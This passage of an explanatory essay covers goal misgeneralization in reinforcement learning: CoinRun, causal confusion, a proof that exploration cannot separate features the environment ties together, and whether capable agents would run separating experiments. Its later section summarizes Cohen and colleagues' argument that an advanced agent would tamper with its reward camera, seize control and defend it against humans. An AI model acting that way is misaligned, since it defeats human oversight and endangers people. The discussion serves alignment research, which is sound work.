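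The second method is to ask the expert. The program runs a mixture of the policies, collects the states they reach and finds those where the policies' actions differ most. The expert says what they would do in those states, and the program gives more weight to the subsets whose policies match the answers. For the car, it would be useful to ask about a state with a pedestrian in the road and the brake light off.

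Running the policies brought performance in MountainCar and Hopper close to that of learners that had never seen the previous action, after only tens of episodes. It also identified the correct features. In Pong and UpNDown it matched the learners without the extra information, and in Enduro it did better than the confounded learner but worse than the learners without the extra information.

De Haan and colleagues compared their expert-query method with DAgger, a widely used method that asks the expert for the right action in states the imitator reaches and retrains on the answers. Their method got higher rewards with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. DAgger has to learn a whole policy from the expert's answers, while their method only uses them to choose among policies it already has.

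Expert queries didn't work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward. A policy can match the expert on most questions and still lose the game through a few important mistakes.

The method also needs features that separate the causes from everything else. For the Atari games, another network first had to compress each image into such features. When de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the variables in MountainCar, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method ran policies and from −140 to −165 when it asked the expert. If one feature contained both the pedestrian and the brake light, no subset of features could keep one and drop the other.

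Another method, GAIL, trains an imitator until its trajectories resemble the expert's. In Hopper, GAIL did about equally well with and without the extra information, although it needed about 1,500 episodes. It has no special procedure for finding causes, but its imitator acts in the environment throughout training, so the result is further evidence that acting can break the correlation.

### Why different behaviour was enough

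In the T-Maze, the signal and the upper row go together because the agent goes up after a green signal. In the car, the brake light and the pedestrian go together because the driver brakes for pedestrians. The policy causes both correlations, so a different policy can break them. The agent can change rows after a green signal, and a car that doesn't brake for pedestrians will soon produce a case in which a pedestrian is present and the light is off.

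The new cases also have to produce different rewards or different expert answers, as they do here. At the purple goal, an agent that saw a green signal gets −1 instead of +1. A policy that waits for the brake light hits the pedestrian, while one that watches the road doesn't. The reward can then correct the agent, provided the agent keeps meeting such cases and its algorithm gives them enough weight.

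Some remedies for causal confusion do not rely on the learner's behaviour. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the state in which an episode begins, without expert queries or rewards. Gajcin and Dusparic set individual features directly and check how a trained policy performs. To do the same in Key2Door, a designer could start the agent beside the door without the key, so that it would not have to reach that state by accident. These methods have similar results to exploration, but they require someone who can set the state of the environment.

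Suau and colleagues limit their own findings in a similar way, using the example of an office robot that fetches coffee or makes copies. It normally goes for coffee along a corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so it goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies instead. The robot could have taken that route at any time during training and learned that being in the printer room doesn't always mean making copies. A wet floor would be a different kind of problem if every floor in training was dry, because the robot could not have found a wet one by exploring.

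Policy confounding differs from the problem in the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, where the designers deliberately built the correlation into the training environment. The agent in CoinRun did not create the correlation by always running to the right.

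## The argument that exploration cannot separate features the environment ties together

Broader exploration helped in the T-Maze because the agent could always walk to a place where its location and the signal disagreed. In an environment with no such place, neither more exploration nor cleverer exploration helps. The proof is short, but it relies on a strict premise that CoinRun meets for some proxy goals and not for others.

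### The claim and its proof

A transition is a single step in which the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a transition reachable if it belongs to some trajectory that begins in a possible starting state and contains only steps the environment allows. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines a state as reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it in training. If training uses many levels, we can treat the level as part of the state, so a transition is reachable if the agent could make it in at least one training level.

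Let R and R′ be two reward functions that give the same reward on every reachable transition. The claim is that every possible history has the same probability under R as under R′, however the agent explores.

A history h is the agent's trajectory so far. The agent's behaviour is a rule π(a | h) that gives the probability of each action after each history. This rule includes the learning algorithm, so it covers agents that act randomly, seek out unfamiliar states, or test causal hypotheses as Lyle and colleagues proposed.

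The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Before the first step, the history contains only the starting state. The probability of that state does not depend on the reward function, so it is the same under R and R′.

Suppose the claim holds for all histories of t steps. One more step adds an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r, which gives:

P_R(new history) = P_R(h) × π(a | h) × P(s′ | s, a) × P_R(r | s, a, s′)

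Each factor on the right stays the same if we replace R with R′:

- P_R(h) is the same by assumption.
- π(a | h) is the same because the agent can respond only to its history.
- P(s′ | s, a) describes how the environment moves, which doesn't depend on the reward function.
- P_R(r | s, a, s′) is the same because R and R′ agree on every reachable transition. If the transition is unreachable, one of the earlier factors is zero, and so is the whole product.

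The claim therefore holds for t + 1 steps. A new episode only adds another starting state, so the argument applies to any number of episodes. It also applies to an agent that sees pictures instead of states, as long as the pictures depend only on what has happened in the environment.

Bayes' rule shows what this means for a learner that weighs the two hypotheses:

P(R | h) / P(R′ | h) = [P(h | R) / P(h | R′)] × [P(R) / P(R′)]

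The first ratio on the right is the likelihood ratio, which the proof shows is 1. A learner that initially assigns R three times the probability of R′ will still do so after a billion steps. Even if R is correct, the learner's preference for it didn't come from the data.

### How much a single exception changes

The result depends on R and R′ agreeing on every reachable transition. If they differ on even one, an agent that always gives every action at least a small fixed chance will eventually make that transition and see which reward follows, because some sequence of actions leads to it with positive probability.

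Random exploration can take a very long time to reach a transition that separates the features. If the transition requires one particular sequence of ten actions, an agent that chooses at random among CoinRun's fifteen actions will get the sequence right about once in 577 billion attempts. Exploration aimed at such transitions can find them far sooner, but only if the environment contains them.

Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for a learner that sees the total return of every possible trajectory but not the individual rewards. These returns determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the rewards on unreachable transitions, which can take any values. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ assigns a number to each state and is zero at the start. It doesn't change a trajectory's return because each step subtracts the Φ that the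 previous step added. An agent that sees its reward at every step can detect the shaping, so only the rewards on unreachable transitions remain undetermined.

When rewards are noisy, one visit to a distinguishing state may not be enough. A lemma in *Near Instance-Optimal PAC Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic MDPs* (2022) gives a lower limit on the number of visits. It compares two environments, M and M′, whose transitions are deterministic and identical but whose rewards may differ. For any event E that depends on the agent's history:

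Σ (expected visits to s, a) × KL(rewards at s, a) ≥ kl(P_M(E), P_M′(E))

The sum runs over states and actions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easy it is to tell from samples which of two distributions they came from, and is zero if the distributions are identical. The kl on the right is the same measure for an event that either happens or doesn't.

Let E be the event that the agent concludes "the reward is for the coin". We want the agent to conclude this 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, which makes the right side about 2.65. Suppose the mean rewards in these two cases differ by 1 in a single state, and the rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each visit to that state then adds 0.5 to the left side, so the agent needs at least 5.3 visits on average. But if the rewards have the same distribution in both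 cases everywhere the agent can go, the left side is zero after any number of visits, and the agent will reach its conclusion equally often whether or not it is true.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) contains a matching formula for environments that differ in their transitions. The evidence is again a sum over visits, so a difference in a place the agent never visits adds nothing to it.

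### Two filled cells out of four

For the moment, let "the end of the level" in CoinRun mean the exact spot where the coin lies in training. Langosco and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. Each training episode then falls into one of the cells of this table:

| | Reaches the end | Doesn't reach the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes the coin** | Reward 10 | Never happens |
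| **Doesn't take the coin** | Never happens | Reward 0 |

A skilled agent might finish 950 out of 1,000 levels, while an adventurous one that keeps trying odd moves might finish 200. The skilled agent would add 950 episodes to the top left cell and 50 to the bottom right, and the adventurous one would add 200 and 800. Both would leave empty the other two cells, which would show whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level.

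Now suppose a program tries to learn the reward as a weighted sum of the two features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

reward = w₀ + w_coin × coin + w_end × end

The episodes with neither feature give w₀ = 0, and those with both give w_coin + w_end = 10. More episodes only repeat these two equations, so the program can learn the sum of the weights but not how to divide it. Weights of 10 and 0 describe a reward only for coins, and weights of 0 and 10 describe a reward only for reaching the end. Weights of −90 and 100 fit just as well, although they would make a coin on its own worth −90.

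In practice, a program will still arrive at particular weights, but they depend on how the programmer encodes the features. A program that starts with all weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, will end up with 5 for the coin and 5 for the end of the level. If the programmer records the end of the level as 0 or 2 instead of 0 or 1, the same procedure gives weights of 2 for the coin and 4 for the end. The program then predicts a reward of 2 for a coin alone and 8 for the end alone, although the episodes and their rewards haven't changed.

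The weighted sum is an assumption. The real reward might be zero unless both features are present, which would also fit the two filled cells.

### Aliasing

Statisticians who design experiments have long known this problem. Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, gives the example of a chemist who wants to know how temperature and a catalyst affect the yield of a reaction. The chemist makes four runs, two at 250° with 1.0% catalyst and two at 200° with 1.5%. The difference between the average yields could come from the lower temperature, the extra catalyst or both. More runs at the same two settings would measure the difference more precisely but wouldn't show which of these caused it.

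Rocke calls the two effects completely confounded. Another name is aliasing, which is clearer here because "confounding" often refers to a hidden common cause, like the potassium deficiency behind both Cheryl's bananas and her migraines. The chemist's problem has no hidden cause, since the chemist chose both settings, knows what they were, and could even have flipped a coin to decide which pair to use for each run.

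This is why Schulte and Poupart's theorem does not solve the problem. Even if no hidden cause affects both an exploring agent's actions and its rewards, as they also argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024), the table can still have two empty cells.

Cheryl's days covered all four combinations of deficiency and banana, so a daily blood test would have been enough to correct her diary. The CoinRun agent already sees both the coin and the end of the level on its screen, but its data lack two of the four combinations, the coin without the end of the level and the end of the level without the coin.

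Experimenters sometimes accept aliasing to save work. Testing every combination of five factors with two settings each takes 32 runs, and Rocke describes a floor wax experiment that used only eight. With fewer runs, some of the calculated effects are sums of more than one effect. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page from a handbook for engineers, describes an experiment with three factors in four runs. The engineer's estimate for the third factor is c₃ + c₁₂, where c₃ is that factor's own effect and c₁₂ is the extra effect of combining the first two. To treat the estimate as c₃, the engineer has to assume that c₁₂ is small.

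That assumption is often reasonable, because combined effects tend to be smaller than the effects of single factors. It is harder to justify assuming that reaching the end of a level is worth nothing and the coin is worth 10. An engineer who doubts the assumption can also run the missing combinations, as the chemist could by trying 250° with 1.5% catalyst. The CoinRun agent has no action that produces its missing combinations.

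Features that usually but not always go together are easier to separate. Rocke's example is predicting students' grades from their parents' education and income. The two are correlated, but some educated parents are poor and some rich parents left school early, so a large enough sample can separate their contributions, which no amount of data could do if the two were completely aliased.

### What exploration can do about a correlation

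Whether exploration can separate two features depends on where their correlation comes from and whether it has exceptions that the agent can reach.

**The agent's policy causes the correlation.** Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate this with a small cross-shaped world. The agent starts at one of the four ends and has to get to the centre. Each starting point has its own background colour, so an agent that always goes straight to the centre sees each colour with only one correct action. It can learn "on this colour, go left" and ignore where it is. If it first wanders to the other ends, it sees every colour with every correct action, and the correlation disappears. The signal and the location in the T-Maze of Suau and colleagues are correlated for the same reason.

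**The environment causes the correlation but allows reachable exceptions.** For example, the cheese may lie in the only passage to the corner of the mouse's maze. The mouse can't move either, but it gets its reward before it reaches the corner. Exceptions may also occur in only a few levels, or in a part of the level that the agent rarely visits, so exploration can find them but may take a long time.

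The environment causes the correlation, and the agent cannot reach any exceptions to it. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The agent could approach the line from any side or avoid it, but it could never touch something yellow that wasn't a line, or a line that wasn't yellow. When they later offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. If the designer wanted lines, this was the wrong choice, but no experience in the training mazes could have shown the agent that.

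This last situation is the only one where we can say the agent won't learn the difference however much it explores. The proof applies directly here because a reward for yellow things and a reward for lines have the same value on every reachable transition.

Exploration therefore helps against some misleading correlations, as in the T-Maze, but not others, as in CoinRun and the yellow line. It can help only if the agent can reach an exception to the correlation, so anyone deciding whether to improve an agent's exploration or change its environment has to check that first.

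### Does the argument prove too much?

The proof doesn't limit what R′ looks like. R′ could agree with R in every training level but give −100 for the coin whenever the sky is a shade of green the agent has never seen. An agent in a new level nearly always encounters states it couldn't have reached in training, and by the proof's standard, its data never determine the reward in those states. Yet agents often do well in new levels, which might suggest that this difficulty rarely matters.

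The cross-shaped world shows why agents can often cope. Weltevrede and colleagues tested their agents on a white background, which no training policy could reach. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training versions perfectly but failed on white. They then trained another agent with their Explore-Go method, in which the agent explores for a random number of steps at the start of each episode and treats the place it reaches as its starting point. This agent did much better on white, although it had never seen white either.

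The second agent could not learn what happens on white by exploring, but it could learn that position predicts the right action on every colour it encountered and that colour alone doesn't. To act correctly on white, it only had to keep ignoring colour. Most learners prefer simple rules of this kind, and that preference is usually enough for them to handle a new colour correctly.

The same preference for simple rules doesn't help with the coin. Both the coin and the end of the level predict the reward perfectly, and a rule that ignores either one is simple. If anything, "go right" is simpler than "find the coin". So the argument matters in practice when the data support two plausible goals equally well, and much less when the alternative is a strange rule about green skies. Langosco and colleagues similarly write that the rewards in their own environments are underspecified, and that goal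 misgeneralization is unavoidable if the algorithm's inductive biases, its built-in preferences among rules that fit the data, don't match what the designer intended.

More exploration does not always give a better result, even when the features can be separated. Weltevrede and colleagues used a maze of four connected rooms to compare Explore-Go with a method that explored throughout training and covered more of the possible states and actions. The second method did worse in new mazes. Its estimates of future reward were less accurate, probably because it visited many states without then following its own policy and observing the results.

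### Rare levels

An exception that exists but rarely occurs can be hard to distinguish from one that doesn't exist. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution. If the program draws N levels independently, the chance that none of them is distinguishing is:

(1 − α)^N

The table gives this chance for three values of N. The middle value is the number of training levels Langosco and colleagues normally used, and the largest is roughly the most Cobbe and colleagues used.

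| Share of distinguishing levels | 1,000 levels | 100,000 levels | 2,000,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 82% |

If a share α of levels distinguishes the features, it takes about 3/α levels to have a 95% chance of including at least one such level. When α is one in a million, that is three million levels.

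An agent's chance of seeing a distinguishing level depends on whether the program keeps drawing new levels. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. If a designer draws a set like this once and it happens to contain no distinguishing levels, the agent will never see one, however long it plays. Drawing more levels would help, because the generator could have produced an exception.

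The agent also has to do something informative in a distinguishing level. If it does so only a fraction q of the time and meets each level once, the chance of learning nothing rises to (1 − αq)^N. With α = 1/1,000, q = 1/10 and N = 1,000, that chance is about 90%, compared with a 37% chance of never meeting a distinguishing level. Even meeting a few may not change what the agent does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when distinguishing levels are rare, a policy can pursue the proxy goal everywhere and still be close to optimal on average.

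Researchers who study cause and effect in human populations make a similar distinction. To estimate a treatment's effect, they need every relevant group to have a non-zero chance of receiving each treatment, a condition called positivity. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* separates two ways of violating it. A treatment may be possible for a group but happen not to appear in the data, or it may be impossible, as a hysterectomy is for someone born without a uterus. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* describes the impossible case as a fundamental limit on what anyone can identify. A larger sample can fix only the first kind of violation.

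An empty cell looks the same whether or not more data would fill it, so we need to know how the data were generated to tell. CoinRun's designer can see from the generator's code that the coin is always at the end of the level, but an agent that has only played the game can't rule out that the next level will put it somewhere else.

Researchers sometimes respond to a violation by restricting the analysis to groups where both treatments occur. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out that this changes the question, because the answer then covers only those groups. Similarly, the guarantee in the defence of ordinary reinforcement learning described earlier covers only levels where the coin is still at the end.

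### When the rewards differ but the behaviour need not

In the cases so far, the data fit two rewards equally well. An agent can also pursue the proxy goal when its data distinguish the two rewards, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward in training.

Skalse and colleagues separate the two problems by asking how much a source of data leaves open about the reward, and how much of that ambiguity a given use can tolerate. If we only want good behaviour in the training levels, we can tolerate any reward function whose best policies are also best under the true one. Training requires no more than this of the agent. In a non-distinguishing level, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues put it, there is never "a training signal against optimally pursuing the proxy goal", even if the two goals give rewards at different moments.

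In Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests game, for example, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses each one to open a chest. It gets a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for picking up a key. A reward for keys would therefore differ from the real one in almost every episode, so the agent has plenty of data to rule it out.

In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. Every key was useful, so an agent lost nothing by trying to collect them all, provided it also visited chests. The test reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

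More exploration would not have taught this agent anything new about rewards. It needed levels where collecting every key wasted time. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent also favored keys because they come up more often than rewards, which makes them an easier target to learn.

CoinRun involves both problems. The coin lies on the ground next to a wall, and the character can jump, so it may well touch the wall above the coin, or come very close, before landing on the coin. If so, the agent has been at the wall without a reward, and its data rule out the hypothesis that the reward is for touching the wall. The table with two empty cells therefore doesn't apply to this version of the proxy goal.

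But the observation hardly affects what the agent learns to do. An agent that runs right, hits the wall and drops onto the coin gets the full reward, so nothing in its training makes running right less likely.

It hardly affects the agent's estimates of future reward either. PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return from each state. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a state at the wall five steps before the coin has a value of 10 × 0.999⁵, or about 9.95. The reward in that state is 0, but an accurate critic gives it almost the same value as the coin.

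The critic learned to value the wall. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and compared the critic's predictions with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, even though both learned from the same trajectories and shared the layers that process the image. In training, the wall always stopped the character, so this difference never affected what the agent did.

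A different kind of learner, one that fits a reward model to each step, could use the unrewarded moments at the wall to conclude that the wall itself gives no reward, and plan accordingly in a new level. But its exploration still couldn't separate getting the coin from the proxy goal in the two-by-two table, which is to reach the spot on the ground where the coin has always been. The proof applies in full to that goal because the character can't stand on the spot in a training level without taking the coin.

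## The view that a capable agent would run the separating experiment itself

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin when it was in a new place. A person who had won a thousand levels by reaching a coin at the far right, and then saw the coin halfway along, would probably realise that they didn't know whether the coin or the far right mattered, and would try both. If capable AI agents do the same, goal misgeneralization will mostly affect agents that are too weak to do much harm.

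Roger Dearnaley, an independent alignment researcher and former AI engineer, argued in a comment on an Alignment Forum post about CoinRun that an agent that meets a coin away from the right-hand end should recognise two hypotheses about its goal that its evidence can't separate, and give them roughly equal probability. It should then try each one or ask a person, update its probabilities, and repeat until it is reasonably sure. Dearnaley argued that any agent that can do scientific research must be able to do this, because research involves finding rival explanations and designing experiments to choose between them. An agent that can't has little ability to improve itself, so Dearnaley considers it less dangerous, unless it has something like superhuman persuasion or control of weapons.

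Dearnaley's essay *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* makes this argument at length. Scientific models only work within limits, and a researcher has to notice when a problem falls outside them. A model of what people want has limits too, so an agent that checks the limits of its scientific models should be just as careful with this one. The essay only covers value learners, agents that try to predict human preferences and act on their best current predictions. Such an agent always has a reason to learn more about what people want, because it can't do its job well otherwise.

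The proof about exploration covers only the training levels, so it is consistent with this view. A capable agent could work out during training that its data don't show whether reward comes from the coin or from the coin's usual location, then test this in the first level where the coin is somewhere else. If rewards have no noise, a single trial is enough.

### A coin that the agent can push

Whether an agent can and will run the experiment depends on four requirements:

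- It can change one feature without changing the other.
- It receives a reward, or another reliable signal, in the new state.
- It represents both features.
- It has a reason to pay for the test.

The original CoinRun does not meet the first requirement. If it had a sixteenth action that pushed the coin one square back towards the start without collecting it, the agent could push the coin ten squares, jump over it and stand where it used to lie. A reward at that point would be for reaching the end. If there were no reward, the agent could go back and try the coin.

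In this version, the coin and the end go together only as long as the agent leaves the coin alone, so the correlation is now policy-induced. Random exploration would also break it, because an agent that picks among the 16 actions at random will push the coin about a dozen times in 200 steps. But an agent that has settled into running right no longer pushes the coin, so it would have to run the test on purpose.

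The reward also has to reach whatever part of the agent draws the conclusion. The network that plays CoinRun receives only the screen image. The training algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the network, and once the designer stops training, rewards no longer affect it. The network could push the coin away and stand at the end of the level, but it would learn nothing from the result. The experiment works if training continues, or if the agent has a memory and can observe its rewards. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* mentions a setting that Krueger and colleagues studied in 2016, in which the agent can look up its reward immediately for a fixed penalty.

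An agent can't form a hypothesis about a coin it doesn't distinguish from the scenery, and the trained CoinRun agent seems not to represent the coin. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* says that the causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem covers everything upstream of the agent's utility, so it would include the coin's position. But the theorem doesn't show that training on levels with a fixed coin produces an agent with such a model.

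Suppose the end is 200 squares away, running one square or making one push takes one step, and the discount factor is again 0.999. An agent that ignores the push gets its reward of 10 after 200 steps, for a return of about 8.19. To run the test, it pushes ten times and runs to the end, which takes 210 steps. If the reward is for the end, the return is about 8.11. If the reward is for the coin, the agent has to go back ten squares, and the return is about 8.02. If the agent considers the two hypotheses equally likely, the test lowers its expected return by about 0.12.

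Trying the coin first would be riskier. The agent loses nothing if the reward is for the coin, since each push saves a step of running. But taking the coin ends the level, so if the reward is for the end, the agent loses the whole 8.19. Dearnaley asks agents to make this kind of comparison by estimating how much they would lose from an experiment under every plausible hypothesis and leaning towards the worst estimate.

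The test is worth losing even 0.12 reward only if the agent expects to meet levels where the coin is somewhere else, because otherwise the answer makes no difference. If it had to guess in such a level, it would be wrong half the time and lose about 8.2 when wrong, or about 4.1 on average. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks it has more than about a 3% chance of ever meeting such a level, but nothing in its training levels suggests that it will. It could also wait and run the test when it meets one, if it still receives rewards then.

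Other experiments would do far more harm. An agent that monitors hospital patients could not let someone deteriorate to test whether its goal is healthy patients or silent alarms. Dearnaley accepts this and expects agents to run only experiments whose likely benefit exceeds their risk.

I think the view assumes that the agent already aims to find out what people want, which is a stronger assumption than that it has some reason to run the experiment. A value learner cares about the answer because its designer gave it that aim. An agent that has only learned to run right lacks the aim, so it might discover that the designer meant it to get the coin and still keep running right.

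### Agents that learned to experiment

Agents can learn to experiment even from recordings of an expert. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert who worked with five variables. The variables influenced one another in a pattern that changed every episode. The expert spent five steps setting each variable in turn and watching the others, then used what it had found to choose the intervention that would make a target variable as large as possible.

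In the recordings, D never affected E, even indirectly. The trained agent then acted for itself in systems where E depended most strongly on D. It set each variable, discovered the link, and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value during the experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to test only those five, even in combinations missing from the recordings.

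A second task is closer to CoinRun, because the agent must find out which feature brings the reward. The objects vary in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent gets a reward for picking up an object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which. A magic wand lets it change a feature of an object, so it can make one object the only square, pick it up and see whether it gets a reward. After three such trials, it loses the wand and has to choose among objects that are each unique in a different way. The agents learned to do this from recordings, and they coped with new combinations of features and harder starting arrangements.

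The wand serves the same purpose as the push in CoinRun, and the task meets the other requirements too. The agent has a memory and is rewarded for each correct choice. The expert in the recordings always experiments before the final choice, so an agent that imitates it needs no reason of its own to experiment. To help the agents represent the features, Lampinen and colleagues also trained them to predict short explanations in words, such as a statement that shape was the relevant feature. Agents without this training learned and generalized less well.

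In another version, the rewarded object was unique in all three respects, so the recordings couldn't show which one mattered. This is the same problem as the coin at the end of the level. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The missing information came from whoever wrote the explanations, not from an experiment by the agent.

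Lampinen and colleagues also described the wand task in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two. The model could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature was the relevant one, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Language models have become much more capable since then, so a current one could probably design such a simple experiment. But Chinchilla's prompt already included the question, whereas an agent in CoinRun would have to notice for itself that there was something to test.

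Earlier work rewarded agents for experimenting. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated robot with three fingers and blocks that differed in mass, size and shape. How far a block moves when the robot pushes it depends on several properties at once, but whether the robot can lift it depends only on its mass. The robot received a reward for action sequences whose outcomes divided the blocks into two clearly separate groups. It learned to lift blocks, which sorted them by mass, and to roll them, which separated spheres from cubes. It learned such skills with about 40% as much data as a conventional planner with an external reward needed.

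The robot could not change a block's mass, so it relied on the researchers to supply light and heavy blocks. Once it had sorted them by mass, it studied another property within each group. If every heavy block had been a cube and every light one a sphere, lifting the blocks and rolling them would have produced the same two groups. The experiments also concerned how objects move rather than what a reward is for, so they show that agents can learn to isolate a feature, but not that they would investigate their own goal.

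### Testing the signal instead of the world

In CoinRun, the game's code gives the reward for reaching the coin, so an agent that ran the test properly would learn the intended goal. Outside a game, the reward has to reach the agent through some physical device, which the agent may be able to experiment on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would do so, with very bad results.

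Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both a distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, and a proximal model, in which the reward equals the number in the camera's image.

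The agent can separate them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the reward will be 0.9, which shows that the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent will try to keep a high number in front of the camera, although the designer wanted a better world.

This experiment meets all four requirements and separates the two goals, yet it leads the agent away from the intended one. It also couldn't have come out the other way. To favour the distal model, the agent would have to receive the number on the box while the camera saw a different one, and the wiring makes that impossible. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that if a reward is a message that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied us, and no observation can refute this.

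A sheet of paper would not be enough, because people would object and switch the agent off, and it would lose all its future rewards. Cohen therefore expects an agent that plans far ahead to wait until it can take control of the device and defend it against everyone, using whatever energy and materials it can get, including those people need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

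In the interview, Cohen lists the assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one before testing them.
- The experiment costs little compared with what the agent can gain.
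- Among the many actions open to the agent, some plan for taking control exists.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The optimistic argument about the coin needs much the same assumptions about hypotheses, planning and easy experiments. Anyone who expects a capable agent to test the coin for those reasons should also expect it to test the camera. A defender could answer that a value learner treats the number only as evidence of what people prefer, so it would learn nothing from a number on a sheet of paper. That would help, but the designer has to build the agent to treat its reward this way, because experimental skill alone won't make it do so. Cohen and colleagues also have concerns about a related approach, inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a goal from people's behaviour.

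### Ways the argument could fail

The agent might favour the distal model too strongly to test it. Cohen thinks this is true of a chess program, because "I get a reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and could be made to report a false win. The program also has no obvious way to test the second hypothesis by moving chess pieces. Cohen expects this protection to weaken in agents that already need a detailed model of cameras and computers to do their work.

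An interviewer suggests showing the agent some tampered rewards in training and marking them as invalid. Cohen replies that if people mark them by pressing a button, the proximal model needs only a small change, so that the reward is the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This makes the model slightly more complicated, and he thinks it is worth studying whether enough such complications would make the agent ignore it.

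A designer could also make the agent short-sighted. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has little to gain from an experiment that uses up one of them, and even less from a long struggle for control. Cohen considers this a real solution, though it rules out tasks that need long-term planning. He has also designed an agent that doesn't plan the way the argument assumes, but he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce one by accident.

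The assumption about taking control is harder to judge. One interviewer points out that large, well-organised groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that doing so is hard. He also doubts that the argument applies to moderately capable agents, because people would soon switch off an agent that misbehaved without gaining control. His conclusion is therefore about agents well beyond human ability, but an agent might be able to run the coin experiment long before it reaches that level.

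The interviewers also raise an objection from the researcher Alex Turner that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, training changes an agent in ways that led to reward in the past, but the agent need not know that rewards exist, let alone pursue them. Cohen answers that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do in each game. The agent could then interfere with that evidence, whether or not we call it reward. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about words when an agent has learned one narrow task, because saying that the agent just wants to win at chess amounts to saying that it strongly favours the distal model.

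Turner's objection fits the CoinRun agent well. The agent learned to run right in one game, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It is therefore unlikely to tamper with the reward, but for the same reason it is unlikely to stop at a coin in an unexpected place to test what earns the reward.

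## Whether questions to a person supply the missing cases

An agent that can't move the coin can still ask somebody about it, which Dearnaley suggested as an alternative to running an experiment. Asking helps because the CoinRun agent can only act in levels where the coin is at the end, while a question can include a description or picture of a level where it isn't. Anyone who knows the game can look at a picture of the character at the end of the level, with the coin untouched far behind it, and say that this deserves no reward.

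The question has to concern a case like this one, in which the two goals call for different answers. A common way to learn what people want is to show them two trajectories, A and B, and ask which is better. The usual model of their answers, named after Bradley and Terry, is:

P(person prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r(A) is the total reward of trajectory A under whatever goal the person has in mind. Suppose A finishes an ordinary training level and B ends in a pit. If the person wants the coin and values it at 10, they prefer A with probability 0.99995. If they want the character to reach the end and value that at 10, the probability is the same. Their answer therefore can't favour either hypothesis, and neither can any number of further answers about ordinary levels.

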